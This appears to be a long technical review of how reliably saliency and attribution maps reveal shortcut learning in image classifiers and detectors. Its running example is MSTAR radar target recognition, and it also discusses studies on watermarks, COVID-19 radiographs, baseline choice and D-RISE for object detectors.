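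Clutter resembles the blur more than the tag. It covers most of the chip and has no outline of its own, and most people can't interpret the texture that distinguishes one patch of grass from another. Saliency maps might therefore do as badly with clutter as with blur, but this is an inference because Adebayo and colleagues did not use radar images.

A reviewer might never come across an image with the hospital tag, but every MSTAR chip contains clutter, so the reviewer of a radar network will always see the cue without recognising it as one. The measure for unknown cues assumes that the cue is absent, so it matters less for radar than the other two measures. On the blur, plain gradients scored 0.21 for the known cue and 0.48 for false alarms.

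The spurious score would be easier to apply to radar than the maps would. For the BTR-70, an experimenter would take images that the network labels as something else, replace the ground in them with ground from the BTR-70 chips, and measure the share whose label changes to BTR-70.

### How 200 people rated the networks

Similarity scores do not measure how people interpret a map, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split them into two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or just the network's predictions. The table shows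 the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because participants did not conclusively reject the spurious network. With a warning, only participants who used TCAV rejected it.

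SmoothGrad did slightly better than this suggests. Among participants without a warning, it lowered the median only for the spurious network, from 4 to 3, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. The clean network stayed at 4. The influential images also lowered the spurious network's median to 3, but they lowered the clean network's too, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general.

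Whether that counts as success depends on how the rating is used. Even a one-point drop could be valuable if a reviewer's doubt leads to a region control, but if the reviewer must simply approve or reject the system, a median of 3, the middle of the scale, will not stop a faulty one. The medians also do not show whether participants doubted the network because they had noticed the cue. In the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues counted how many students mentioned snow, and a similar count here would have helped. SmoothGrad's median stayed at 3 even when participants knew that there might be a spurious cue, which is not encouraging.

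### A trained classifier in place of the user

People might miss information that is present in the maps. To look for it, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They used the maps from 70 networks of each kind to train the second classifier to tell from one map whether the network behind it was spurious, then tested it on the remaining 60 networks and on new images.

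The theory behind the test comes from information theory. If the judge is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and clean networks produce the same range of maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. In practice the judges were not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead. Guessing gives 0.5.

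They planted a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image, and tested two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. These were the judge's accuracies with integrated gradients:

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
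| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The maps contained information about the shortcut, even when it was noise, which is as diffuse as a blur. But the nearly perfect results on 3dshapes are odd. Cardozo and colleagues also constructed "ideal" maps, which highlight the cue whenever it matters and the shape otherwise. For images from other classes without the cue, the ideal maps from spurious and clean networks are identical, and the judge scored about chance (0.492). With real maps of such images, the judge almost always distinguished the two kinds of network, so it must have used something other than a highlighted cue. Training with a shortcut may change fine details throughout the map. Cardozo and colleagues write that a person would see no obvious sign in these maps, and describe the information as "often imperceptible to human users".

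Their ideal maps also exposed a problem with the SSIM measures. On the known-cue measure, pure noise scored 0.965, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal maps. The judge's accuracy differed much more, at 0.823 for ideal maps and 0.512 for noise. One possible reason for the high noise score is the constant in the SSIM formula, which pushes the result towards 1 when both maps contain only small values. The rule of thumb that 0.75 means high similarity therefore does not hold for every kind of map, and the figures from Adebayo and colleagues are safest for comparing methods within one task.

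A reviewer would struggle to use such a judge. It was not given the cue's location, but it learned from 70 networks with exactly that cue and 70 without it. The cue was therefore unknown only in a limited sense, because someone had to know it to plant it. A radar reviewer would need a similar collection of clean networks. Shuffling the clutter between the MSTAR classes before training could produce them, but only someone who already suspected the clutter would think to do this. It would also require the training data, the manufacturer's training procedure and a lot of computing. A reviewer who had the shuffled chips could use them to test the finished network directly.

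Even a judge that is right 80% of the time raises many false alarms if shortcuts are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 networks rely on a shortcut and that the judge is right about 80% of both these networks and the clean ones. It flags 8 of the 10 networks with shortcuts and 18 of the 90 clean ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings are correct. Combining maps from many images might raise that fraction, though maps from one network are likely to share their errors.

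The method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also needs comparison networks. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and compares the rankings across three models at a time. Permutation tests over the whole dataset then check whether a difference is larger than random reshuffling would produce. This is more systematic than looking at maps one by one, but a reviewer with a single network cannot do it.

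### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A newer experiment separates what a network has learned from what stands out in the image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class. In another, half of each class had it, so it did not help. A third set had no watermarks. The networks trained on each set then classified the same test images with and without the watermark.

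The networks that could use the watermark did use it. Their AUROC (the probability of rating a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image) fell from 92% on test images with the same imbalance to 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

The maps hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. For five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, the ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and 1 when it was absent, regardless of which training set the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or useless in training explained only 2–3%. An edge detector gave much the same pattern.

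Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance of all, but this may not show that the maps are unfaithful. The watermark did affect those networks, whose AUROC was 90% on ordinary images and 85% on the test set in which most dogs had a watermark. A faithful map could highlight the watermark because it changed the output, even though the network had learned nothing about it.

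That defence is weaker for the networks trained with equally distributed watermarks. Their AUROC stayed at about 89% on every test set, yet the watermarked area still received about twice the average importance. Such a network could be using the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture, which would be harmless. A reviewer cannot tell from the map whether the network is doing this or using the watermark as a shortcut.

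Clark and colleagues also inverted how the software stored brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new networks, which performed just as well. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. These methods were evidently responding to the numbers that encode brightness, which suggests they would also favour the bright vehicles in MSTAR chips.

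In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues planted a cue that covers the whole image by darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 97% to 64% when brightness no longer went with the class. For four of the five methods, the importance assigned to the lightness channel mainly depended on the brightness of the test image. Deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation, did respond slightly differently when brightness had been informative in training. With a different cue and measure, this experiment supports Adebayo and colleagues' finding that diffuse cues are hard to see in maps.

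The study has limits. It used one type of convolutional network, left every method on its default settings, and discarded the signs of the attributions, even though the signs can matter a good deal. It tested five methods, which did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion.

Grad-CAM looks better in a small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which added a white 5 × 5 pixel marker to the corner of every automobile image in the training set and to none of the cat images. When the marker was present, the brightest point of the map was on it in 96% of images for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. When the marker was absent, the brightest point was still in that corner in 56% of images for plain gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM. A reviewer might well notice that the maps repeatedly highlight an empty corner.

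This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues' result for unknown cues, but the marker is an unusually easy case because it appeared in the same place in every automobile image, so an empty corner was evidence for a cat. Clutter, by contrast, is present in every chip and is not confined to one corner.

### Attribution on the object as a test of soundness

Reviewers and researchers often assume that a sound classifier's attribution falls on the object, and that attribution on the background suggests a problem. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with computer-generated traffic signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They made six datasets with 82 types of sign. In three datasets, each sign appeared in its most likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside. In the other three, the surroundings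 were random. The datasets also differed in how much the camera angle varied.

They trained three networks on each dataset and measured

pixel ratio = positive attribution on the sign / positive attribution in the whole image

The results below are for signs seen from the front. All the networks received the same test images, in which the surroundings matched the sign.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings in training | Kernel SHAP, matching surroundings in training | Grad-CAM, random surroundings in training | Grad-CAM, matching surroundings in training |
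|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Networks trained with matching surroundings usually had a lower ratio, so the measure responded to the background cue on average. But the ratio varied much more between architectures. If a reviewer required a Kernel SHAP ratio of at least 0.7, both versions of ResNet50 would pass and every ConvNeXt would fail, regardless of the backgrounds in their training data. The effect of the surroundings also depended on the attribution method. Training with matching surroundings gave ConvNeXt-Small a higher ratio under Grad-CAM but a lower one under Kernel SHAP.

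A legitimate change in the task affected the Kernel SHAP ratio more than the background cue did. When Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small on signs of a single shape, the ratio rose by 0.030 to 0.074, whereas removing the background cue changed it by at most 0.026. They suggest that a network has to use the border between sign and background when shape helps to identify the sign, much as a radar network may use the outline of a shadow.

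However, the planted cue was weak. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on frontal signs in matching surroundings, scored 99.89% on test images with matching surroundings and 99.80% when the surroundings were random. The signs were so easy to read that the network could classify them almost without the background. MSTAR clutter is far more informative, and a network that relied heavily on it might show a larger drop in the ratio. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not in itself a defect, but that its cause should be investigated.

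The pixel ratio can also produce the opposite error. In an example in *Lost in Context* (2024), the attribution falls on a sofa even though the surrounding lakeside scene influences the prediction, so a reviewer using the ratio would approve the map.

### Searching for cues nobody has named

Some recent methods combine maps from a whole dataset, which might reveal a cue that no single map shows clearly. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled segments, such as sky or grass, and summarises the attribution for each. In its tests, this revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. The approach depends on the software segmenting the cue separately. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of a related method on their own cues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and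 did not work for the stripe or the blur. For radar, existing outlines of target, shadow and clutter could supply the segments, but the total attribution for clutter would not show which property of the clutter mattered.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that an audit that relies on averaging can miss cues that change position or affect only some images. It therefore alters the regions its maps identify and checks whether the network's performance changes. Benchmarks are also starting to include diffuse cues. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants a background cue and a colour cast as well as the usual patch.

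### Shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

Maps have helped expose shortcuts that nobody planted. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American institution. Any consistent difference between these sources would predict the diagnosis, much as the ground predicts the vehicle in MSTAR.

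The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the image, and the image edges. These highlights gave DeGrave and colleagues specific cues to test. But they already had good reason to suspect a shortcut, because they knew how the dataset was assembled and had seen the networks lose half of their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals.

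The researchers looked for evidence beyond the maps. They first checked for other explanations of the lower performance, but it persisted with simpler networks and with stricter labels for the positive images. They then trained image generators to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the lungs but also added or removed side markers, and the classifiers assigned most of the altered images to the other class.

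The most direct evidence came when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so image editing alone did not explain the change. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the radiograph, to imitate a difference in patient positioning, also raised the odds.

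Testing at other hospitals would not have been enough to rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If these are correlated with the diagnosis there too, a network can use them and still score well. Similarly, testing a radar network at a second site could miss a shortcut if the data collected there had the same flaw as the original data.

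Without such follow-up tests, the maps support only a tentative conclusion. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight signs of disease but also tubes, annotations and monitor wires, which it says "possibly" represent shortcuts.

A side marker suggests a test more readily than a highlighted patch of clutter does, but a radar reviewer could test the patch by adapting the control that DeGrave and colleagues used. The reviewer would replace the patch with ground from another vehicle's chips and, separately, with different ground from the same vehicle's chips. If only the first replacement changes the network's classification, the change depends on which vehicle's chips the ground came from, not on the editing itself.

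## How maps vary with settings, noise and tampering

The units of the image, a setting in the attribution software or the random numbers used in training can each change a map while the network's answers stay the same. A reviewer who investigates a highlighted patch of clutter may therefore be wrong to assume that the network caused the highlight.

### A shift that changes only the map

Suppose a network has one input x and the output f(x) = 2x + 1, so an input of 3 gives 7. If the sensor software starts adding 10 to every value, an engineer can keep the outputs the same by lowering the constant by 2 × 10, which gives g(x) = 2x − 19. The old input of 3 now arrives as 13, and g(13) is again 7.

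The two networks, f and g, give the same output for every image, and both have a gradient of 2. But Input×Gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for f and 13 × 2 = 26 for g. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same two values, since f(3) − f(0) = 6 and g(13) − g(0) = 26.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) extends this argument to whole networks. Adding m to the input x means that a first-layer neuron that computed w·x + b now computes w·x + w·m + b. Lowering b by w·m cancels the change, so every later layer receives the same numbers as before.

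One study compared two networks on handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other taking the same images shifted to −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while Input×Gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. SmoothGrad was as stable as the method whose maps it averaged. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifts with the images. This works only if the shift is the same for every pixel.

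Both 6 and 26 are correct. Each is the rise in the output relative to an input of zero, and zero stands for a different brightness in each encoding. But a coloured map doesn't show the reviewer which brightness counted as zero.

Radar images are often stored in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(A/A₀) for a pixel of amplitude A and a reference level A₀. Changing the reference level adds the same number to every pixel, so it is this kind of shift. The table below applies it to a vehicle pixel four times as bright as the ground, a difference of about 12 decibels. The gradient is 1 at both pixels, and the engineer has adjusted the network so that the shift does not change its outputs.

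| Reference level | Ground pixel (dB) | Vehicle pixel (dB) | Input×Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 22 | Both pixels highlighted, the vehicle about twice as strongly |
| Raised by 10 dB | 0 | 12 | Only the vehicle highlighted |
| Raised by 22 dB | −12 | 0 | Only the ground highlighted, with a negative score |

If the display ignores signs, a reviewer could trust the network or suspect it of a background shortcut, depending only on the reference level.

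Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy. Shaya, for example, takes the logarithm of each MSTAR chip and stretches the contrast between its 1st and 99th percentiles. A decibel shift moves both percentiles equally, so the stretch cancels it. But the stretch also sets a new zero point, and an Input×Gradient map depends on where that point lies.

### Choosing a baseline

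Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline for photographs because a black image signifies that no objects are present. They added that an image of noise does too, though black may give cleaner maps of edges. In a radar image, black looks like shadow, which is evidence of an object. In a decibel image, zero represents an amplitude equal to the reference level, so it isn't black.

The choice of baseline depends on what it should mean for a feature to be "missing", a question that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) calls critical to interpretability research. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the zero baseline as "often pathological", because a map can then fail to distinguish pixels that matter to the model's output from pixels that merely differ from zero.

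Filling a hidden region raises the same problem. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) describe an aerial photograph that a network labelled as agricultural land with a score of 0.90. Blacking out a patch of the farmland raised the score to 0.99, so an occlusion map would show the patch as evidence against the correct answer. They also note that a zero baseline has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

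Suppose a radar network computes its BTR-70 score by adding a number for the vehicle to a number for the ground. The ground number is 1 for ground from the BTR-70 chips, 0.4 for black, 0.2 for noise, and 0 for ground from other vehicles' chips. The credit for the ground is 1 minus the number for whatever replaces it.

| Replacement for the ground | Credit for the ground | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
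| Black | 0.6 | Would the score fall if the ground looked like shadow? |
| Random noise | 0.8 | Would it fall if the ground lost its natural texture? |
| Ground from other BTR-70 chips | 0 | Does the score depend on this particular patch of the field? |
| Ground from another vehicle's chips | 1 | Does the score depend on whose ground it is? |

Each credit correctly answers its own question, but a reviewer who used ground from other BTR-70 chips would miss the background shortcut entirely.

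The choice of baseline can have a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 photographs using DiffID, a faithfulness score on which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The baseline also changed which method scored highest. The paper's own method, SIG, scored higher than another method, GIG, with the zero and blurred baselines but slightly lower with the mean colour (0.325 against 0.332).

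*Visual-TCAV* (2024) found much less variation when it applied integrated gradients to a network's internal feature maps to score whole concepts. A zero baseline and a dataset-average baseline gave similar results, and a random-noise baseline largely preserved the ranking of the images. This is probably because a zero in a feature map usually means a pattern is absent, whereas a zero in a radar image can be part of a vehicle's shadow.

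### Patch size and layer

The size of the patches that a method hides can affect how much credit the background gets. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, KernelSHAP used large square patches that covered parts of the vehicle and the nearby ground, so its maps were less concentrated on the vehicle. Feature ablation used blocks of 3 × 3 pixels and gave sharper maps for the same networks. Bauer and colleagues used default settings throughout and write that finding the best settings for SAR needs more research.

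Small patches cause the opposite problem. Klotz and colleagues point out that hiding a small part of a large, uniform area may not lower the score, because the rest of the area still supports the same answer. LIME then gives all the patches nearly equal and unreliable importance. On an MSTAR chip, a vehicle of 40 × 40 pixels covers about 10% of the image. An 11 × 11 square, the size that Belloni and colleagues used, hides less than 1% of the rest of the image. Occlusion with such a square is much more likely to reveal that a network depends on a turret than that it depends on grass.

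For Grad-CAM and related methods, the user also chooses a layer. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their feature maps record simple patterns such as edges and bright points, so an early-layer map can look more precise just because it resembles the image. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* compared methods at shallow layers of a SAR network and preferred its own method because its maps had less noise and a finer outline of the target.

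### Speckle and other small changes

Speckle can make a map grainy even if the network is equally sensitive to every pixel of ground. In a radar amplitude image without averaging, fully developed speckle has a standard deviation of about 52% of the mean brightness. If the gradients are equal across a uniform field, an Input×Gradient map has the same relative variation. A slight change in viewing angle changes the speckle and moves the bright spots in the map.

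Hu and colleagues measured how far maps of an MSTAR network moved under small changes to the image. Their sensitivity index is

SEN = max ‖ψ(I′) − ψ(I)‖

where ψ(I) is the map of the chip I, and the maximum is over altered chips I′ within a fixed distance of it.

| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 269.31 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 48.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.44 |
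| SHAP | 3.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.41 |
| Fusion-Shap (their own method) | 2.13 |

These numbers are hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the maps or how large the changes to the chips were. Multiplying every score in a map by ten multiplies its sensitivity by ten without changing the picture. Comparing SmoothGrad with plain gradients is safer because they have the same units. But averaging 50 independent noisy maps should reduce the noise only about sevenfold, and the table shows a 67-fold drop, so scaling may explain part of the drop.

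Low sensitivity is not enough, since a method that always returned the same map would have zero sensitivity. *COSE* (2023) therefore tests whether maps stay the same when the prediction does and change when the prediction changes. It found that these two goals often conflict, and that Grad-CAM did better overall than the other methods tested.

### Networks that differ only in the random seed

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order. The random seed, a number that fixes these choices, has no connection with the task. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks on digits and chest radiographs, changing only the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate (how often training switches off neurons at random). They then trained a simple classifier to tell from a SHAP or integrated gradients map which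 of two networks had produced it. With M as the classifier's accuracy, they defined

consistency = 1 − average of 2 |M − 0.5|

so guessing gives 1 and perfect separation gives 0. For four digit networks with different seeds, the classifier was right 97–98% of the time, which gives a consistency of about 0.05. Yet over different seeds, the accuracy of such networks on the digits varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The average consistency for neural networks was about 33%, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training involves less randomness.

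*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) seems to contradict this. It trained several architectures, each with ten seeds, to predict people's judgments of image authenticity. Across seeds, Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent, and LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85.

Both findings can be true because the measures differ. Two maps may highlight the same object and still differ by a faint pattern that a classifier can learn. Watson and colleagues also scored their classifier on the maps used to train it, which makes separation easier. LIME's correlation may be inflated because LIME scores the same patches of an image for every network. Neither measure directly tests whether a new seed moves the highlight from the vehicle to the ground, which is the main question for a reviewer.

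Region controls are easier to compare across seeds. Over Shaya's three training runs, accuracy on the 16-pixel frame of MSTAR clutter averaged 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The information in the clutter was available to every run, though a network trained on whole chips might use more or less of it depending on the seed.

### Finding scatterers that deceive a network

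Besides instability, a map can change because someone has altered the scene to mislead the network, and the map can then help to find the alteration. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial scatterers, small radar-reflecting objects attached to a vehicle to make a network misclassify it. In their MSTAR tests, one scatterer reduced accuracy from 97–98% to 38–48%, and three reduced it to 8–17%.

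Their defence is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. The software draws several sets of weights and classifies the chip with each. If one set gives a high-confidence classification of T-72 and another gives one of BTR-70, the disagreement signals an unfamiliar image. With an alarm threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of clean chips, the system caught 81–92% of the altered ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10%, it caught 66–86%.

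To locate the scatterers, Ye and colleagues made a guided backpropagation map for each set of weights. They divided each pixel's average score S by 1 + σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel's score across the maps, and highlighted only the highest-scoring pixels. The table gives the percentage of scatterers found, as a range over three networks.

| Scatterers on the vehicle | 10 pixels highlighted | 50 pixels highlighted | 100 pixels highlighted |
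|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54.7–73.6 | 81.3–90.7 | 88.7–94.4 |
| Two | 33.5–50.5 | 63.9–77.9 | 77.3–86.3 |
| Three | 23.5–36.3 | 54.9–67.0 | 68.9–79.6 |

Across all tests, 10 pixels hit 23.5% to 73.6% of the scatterers, and 50 pixels hit 54.9% to 90.7%. This is much better than chance. If a scatterer's echo covered 10 pixels, 50 random pixels on a 40 × 40 vehicle would hit it about 27% of the time.

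The measure counts only hits, so it doesn't penalise a map for highlighting parts of the vehicle that were not tampered with. A clean chip that sets off a false alarm would also get 50 highlighted pixels. Ye and colleagues did not compare their maps with a plain brightness map or an edge detector. That comparison would be useful because guided backpropagation maps can look much like edge detection, as Adebayo and colleagues found, and a strong scatterer may produce a sharp bright point.

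Still, these maps often highlighted the scatterer, which was known to be the correct answer. But a scatterer is compact, like the hospital tag in the planted-shortcut experiments, so the result is weak evidence that the same maps would reveal a network's dependence on clutter.

### Maps supplied by a developer

Even an honest developer can produce misleading maps by trying several settings and keeping the maps that look most sensible. Suppose a faulty network has a 10% chance of producing a reassuring map under any one setting. If the results were independent, trying 20 settings would produce at least one reassuring map 88% of the time. In practice the results are related, so the figure would probably be lower, but a reviewer who sees only the chosen map cannot correct for the other settings tried.

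Research has also shown that people can deliberately alter a network's maps while barely changing its predictions. Good accuracy on the reviewer's own test images is therefore no evidence that the supplied maps are genuine.

To make a map interpretable, the developer should at least disclose the image preparation, baseline, patch size, layer and random seed, and how they chose the displayed chips. A reviewer who also has the network and the original chips can recompute the maps to check whether they come from that network under the stated settings. This can expose mistakes, edited pictures and selectively chosen examples. The reviewer can also change the baseline or layer and see whether the highlight stays on the vehicle.

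A reviewer cannot always reproduce a supplied map exactly. *MRxaI* (2023), a study of medical images, notes that LIME can give different explanations for the same image even with the same random seed. A reviewer should therefore run such a method several times and check whether the supplied map differs from the new maps more than they differ from one another.

Recomputing a map cannot show that the attribution method is faithful. If the method misses the influence of shadow, a second run will miss it too. If someone has altered the network to produce reassuring maps, recomputing them will give the same misleading result. Replacing the ground in the reviewer's own chips avoids this problem, because the test measures the network's classifications without using a map.

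## Infrared and visible-light target detectors

Many infrared and visible-light systems search a whole scene instead of receiving a chip with one vehicle in the middle. They use a detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a class. If the scene contains a tank and two trucks, a single saliency map mixes the evidence for all three, so each explanation has to concern one box and one class.

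Detector training gives some protection against background shortcuts, because the training images contain large areas of ground with no vehicle on them. A detector that responded to the ground alone would draw boxes in these empty areas. But it could still use the vehicle to place the box and the ground to choose the class. If every T-72 stood on sand and every truck on grass, the detector could find both by their outlines and classify them by the terrain.

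Explanation methods designed for classifiers do not explain bounding boxes well. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors but cannot explain a box's location. In a medical example from *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), a detector drew two boxes, although only the left one contained a nodule. Of the methods compared, only D-RISE gave each box its own explanation.

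### How D-RISE explains one box

D-RISE extends the random masks of RISE to detectors. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, describe the procedure:

1. Write the detection as a list of numbers: the corners of the box, an objectness score of 1 (the probability that the box contains an object of any kind), and a probability of 1 for the chosen class.
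2. Generate random masks and hide parts of the image with each one.
3. Run the detector on every masked image and collect the boxes it proposes.
4. Compare each proposed box with the original detection, and keep the highest similarity for each mask.
5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its similarity.

The similarity between the original detection t and a proposed box j is

s = IoU(t, j) × (Pₜ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖) × Oⱼ

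IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The middle term compares their class probabilities P, and Oⱼ is the objectness of the proposed box. Because the terms are multiplied, a low value for any one makes the similarity low.

Suppose a detector has found a T-72. Under one mask, it proposes a box with an overlap of 0.9, an objectness of 0.9, and probabilities of 0.9 for "T-72" and 0.1 for "BTR-70". The similarity is about 0.81. If another mask hides the turret and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, the similarity falls to about 0.20. Masks that leave the turret visible therefore get about four times the weight, and the turret appears bright in the map.

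The similarity would also fall to 0.20 if the class stayed the same but the box shrank until the overlap was only 0.22. A bright region may therefore have determined where the detector placed the box rather than how it classified the vehicle. A reviewer who suspects that the ground determines the class would do better to compare only boxes in nearly the same place and weight the masks by the class term alone.

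D-RISE needs only the boxes and scores that a detector outputs, so it works even when the detector's internals are inaccessible. It can also help explain why a detector missed an object. In one photograph with an undetected backpack, the saliency map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had found some evidence for the backpack but discarded it.

The method is slow. With 5,000 masks, one image took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3, which processes the image in a single pass, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions before classifying them. The masks usually had a 16 × 16 grid. On an image 640 pixels wide, each cell would be 40 pixels wide, so one cell could contain both a distant vehicle and the ground around it. A finer grid separates the vehicle from the ground better but needs more masks.

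Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on everyday photographs with YOLOv3. The brightest point of the map fell inside the object's box for 97% of detections, compared with 73% for plain gradients and 52% for Grad-CAM. They point out that this measure assumes the detector uses only the object. They also removed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the detection disappeared. D-RISE scored only slightly better than plain gradients on this test (0.044 against 0.046, where lower is better). The comparison favoured D-RISE, because the score included the position of the box, while the other two methods explained only the class probability.

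Randomising the detector's weights made the D-RISE maps unintelligible. In another test, a shortcut was planted by placing a coloured dot on a top corner of every box that contained a fire hydrant or a stop sign. A YOLOv3 trained on these images did about 11% worse on hydrants and 13% worse on stop signs when the dots were absent. When the dot was moved away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes reported another hydrant on empty background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average of many hydrant maps also had a bright corner, which might have alerted someone who did not know about the dots.

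This is good evidence that D-RISE can expose a compact cue in a fixed position. The experiment did not test a diffuse cue, such as blur or ground texture, or measure how often a clean detector's maps would also highlight the dot.

### The same scenes in four bands

Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021), of the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, compared saliency maps across visible light and infrared in *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*. They used scenes from a university campus, recorded by day and night with one visible-light and three infrared cameras. The objects included people, cars, bicycles and traffic cones, but no military vehicles.

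They trained one EfficientDet-D0 detector for each band and another on visible and mid-wave infrared images together. They used four fifths of the images for training and the rest for testing. For the highest-scoring box in each test image, they made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, RISE and SIDU, a method that uses the network's own feature maps as masks. The table gives each method's deletion and insertion scores. Deletion removes the pixels that the map ranks as most important first, and lower scores are better. Insertion starts with a blurred image and restores those pixels first, so higher scores are better.

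| Training images | Grad-CAM, deletion / insertion | RISE, deletion / insertion | SIDU, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.13 / 0.34 | 0.11 / 0.38 |
| Near infrared | 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| Mid-wave infrared | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.54 | 0.13 / 0.58 |
| Long-wave infrared | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.61 |
| Visible and mid-wave | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.67 |

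The differences between bands are hard to interpret. From near infrared to long-wave infrared, insertion improves for every method while deletion gets worse. Both numbers would rise if a detector simply gave its boxes higher scores, even if the maps were no more faithful. Bayer and colleagues also found by eye that the highlighted areas were more diffuse in visible light than in infrared, and that training on both kinds of image made the maps more focused, but neither difference is evidence of faithfulness.

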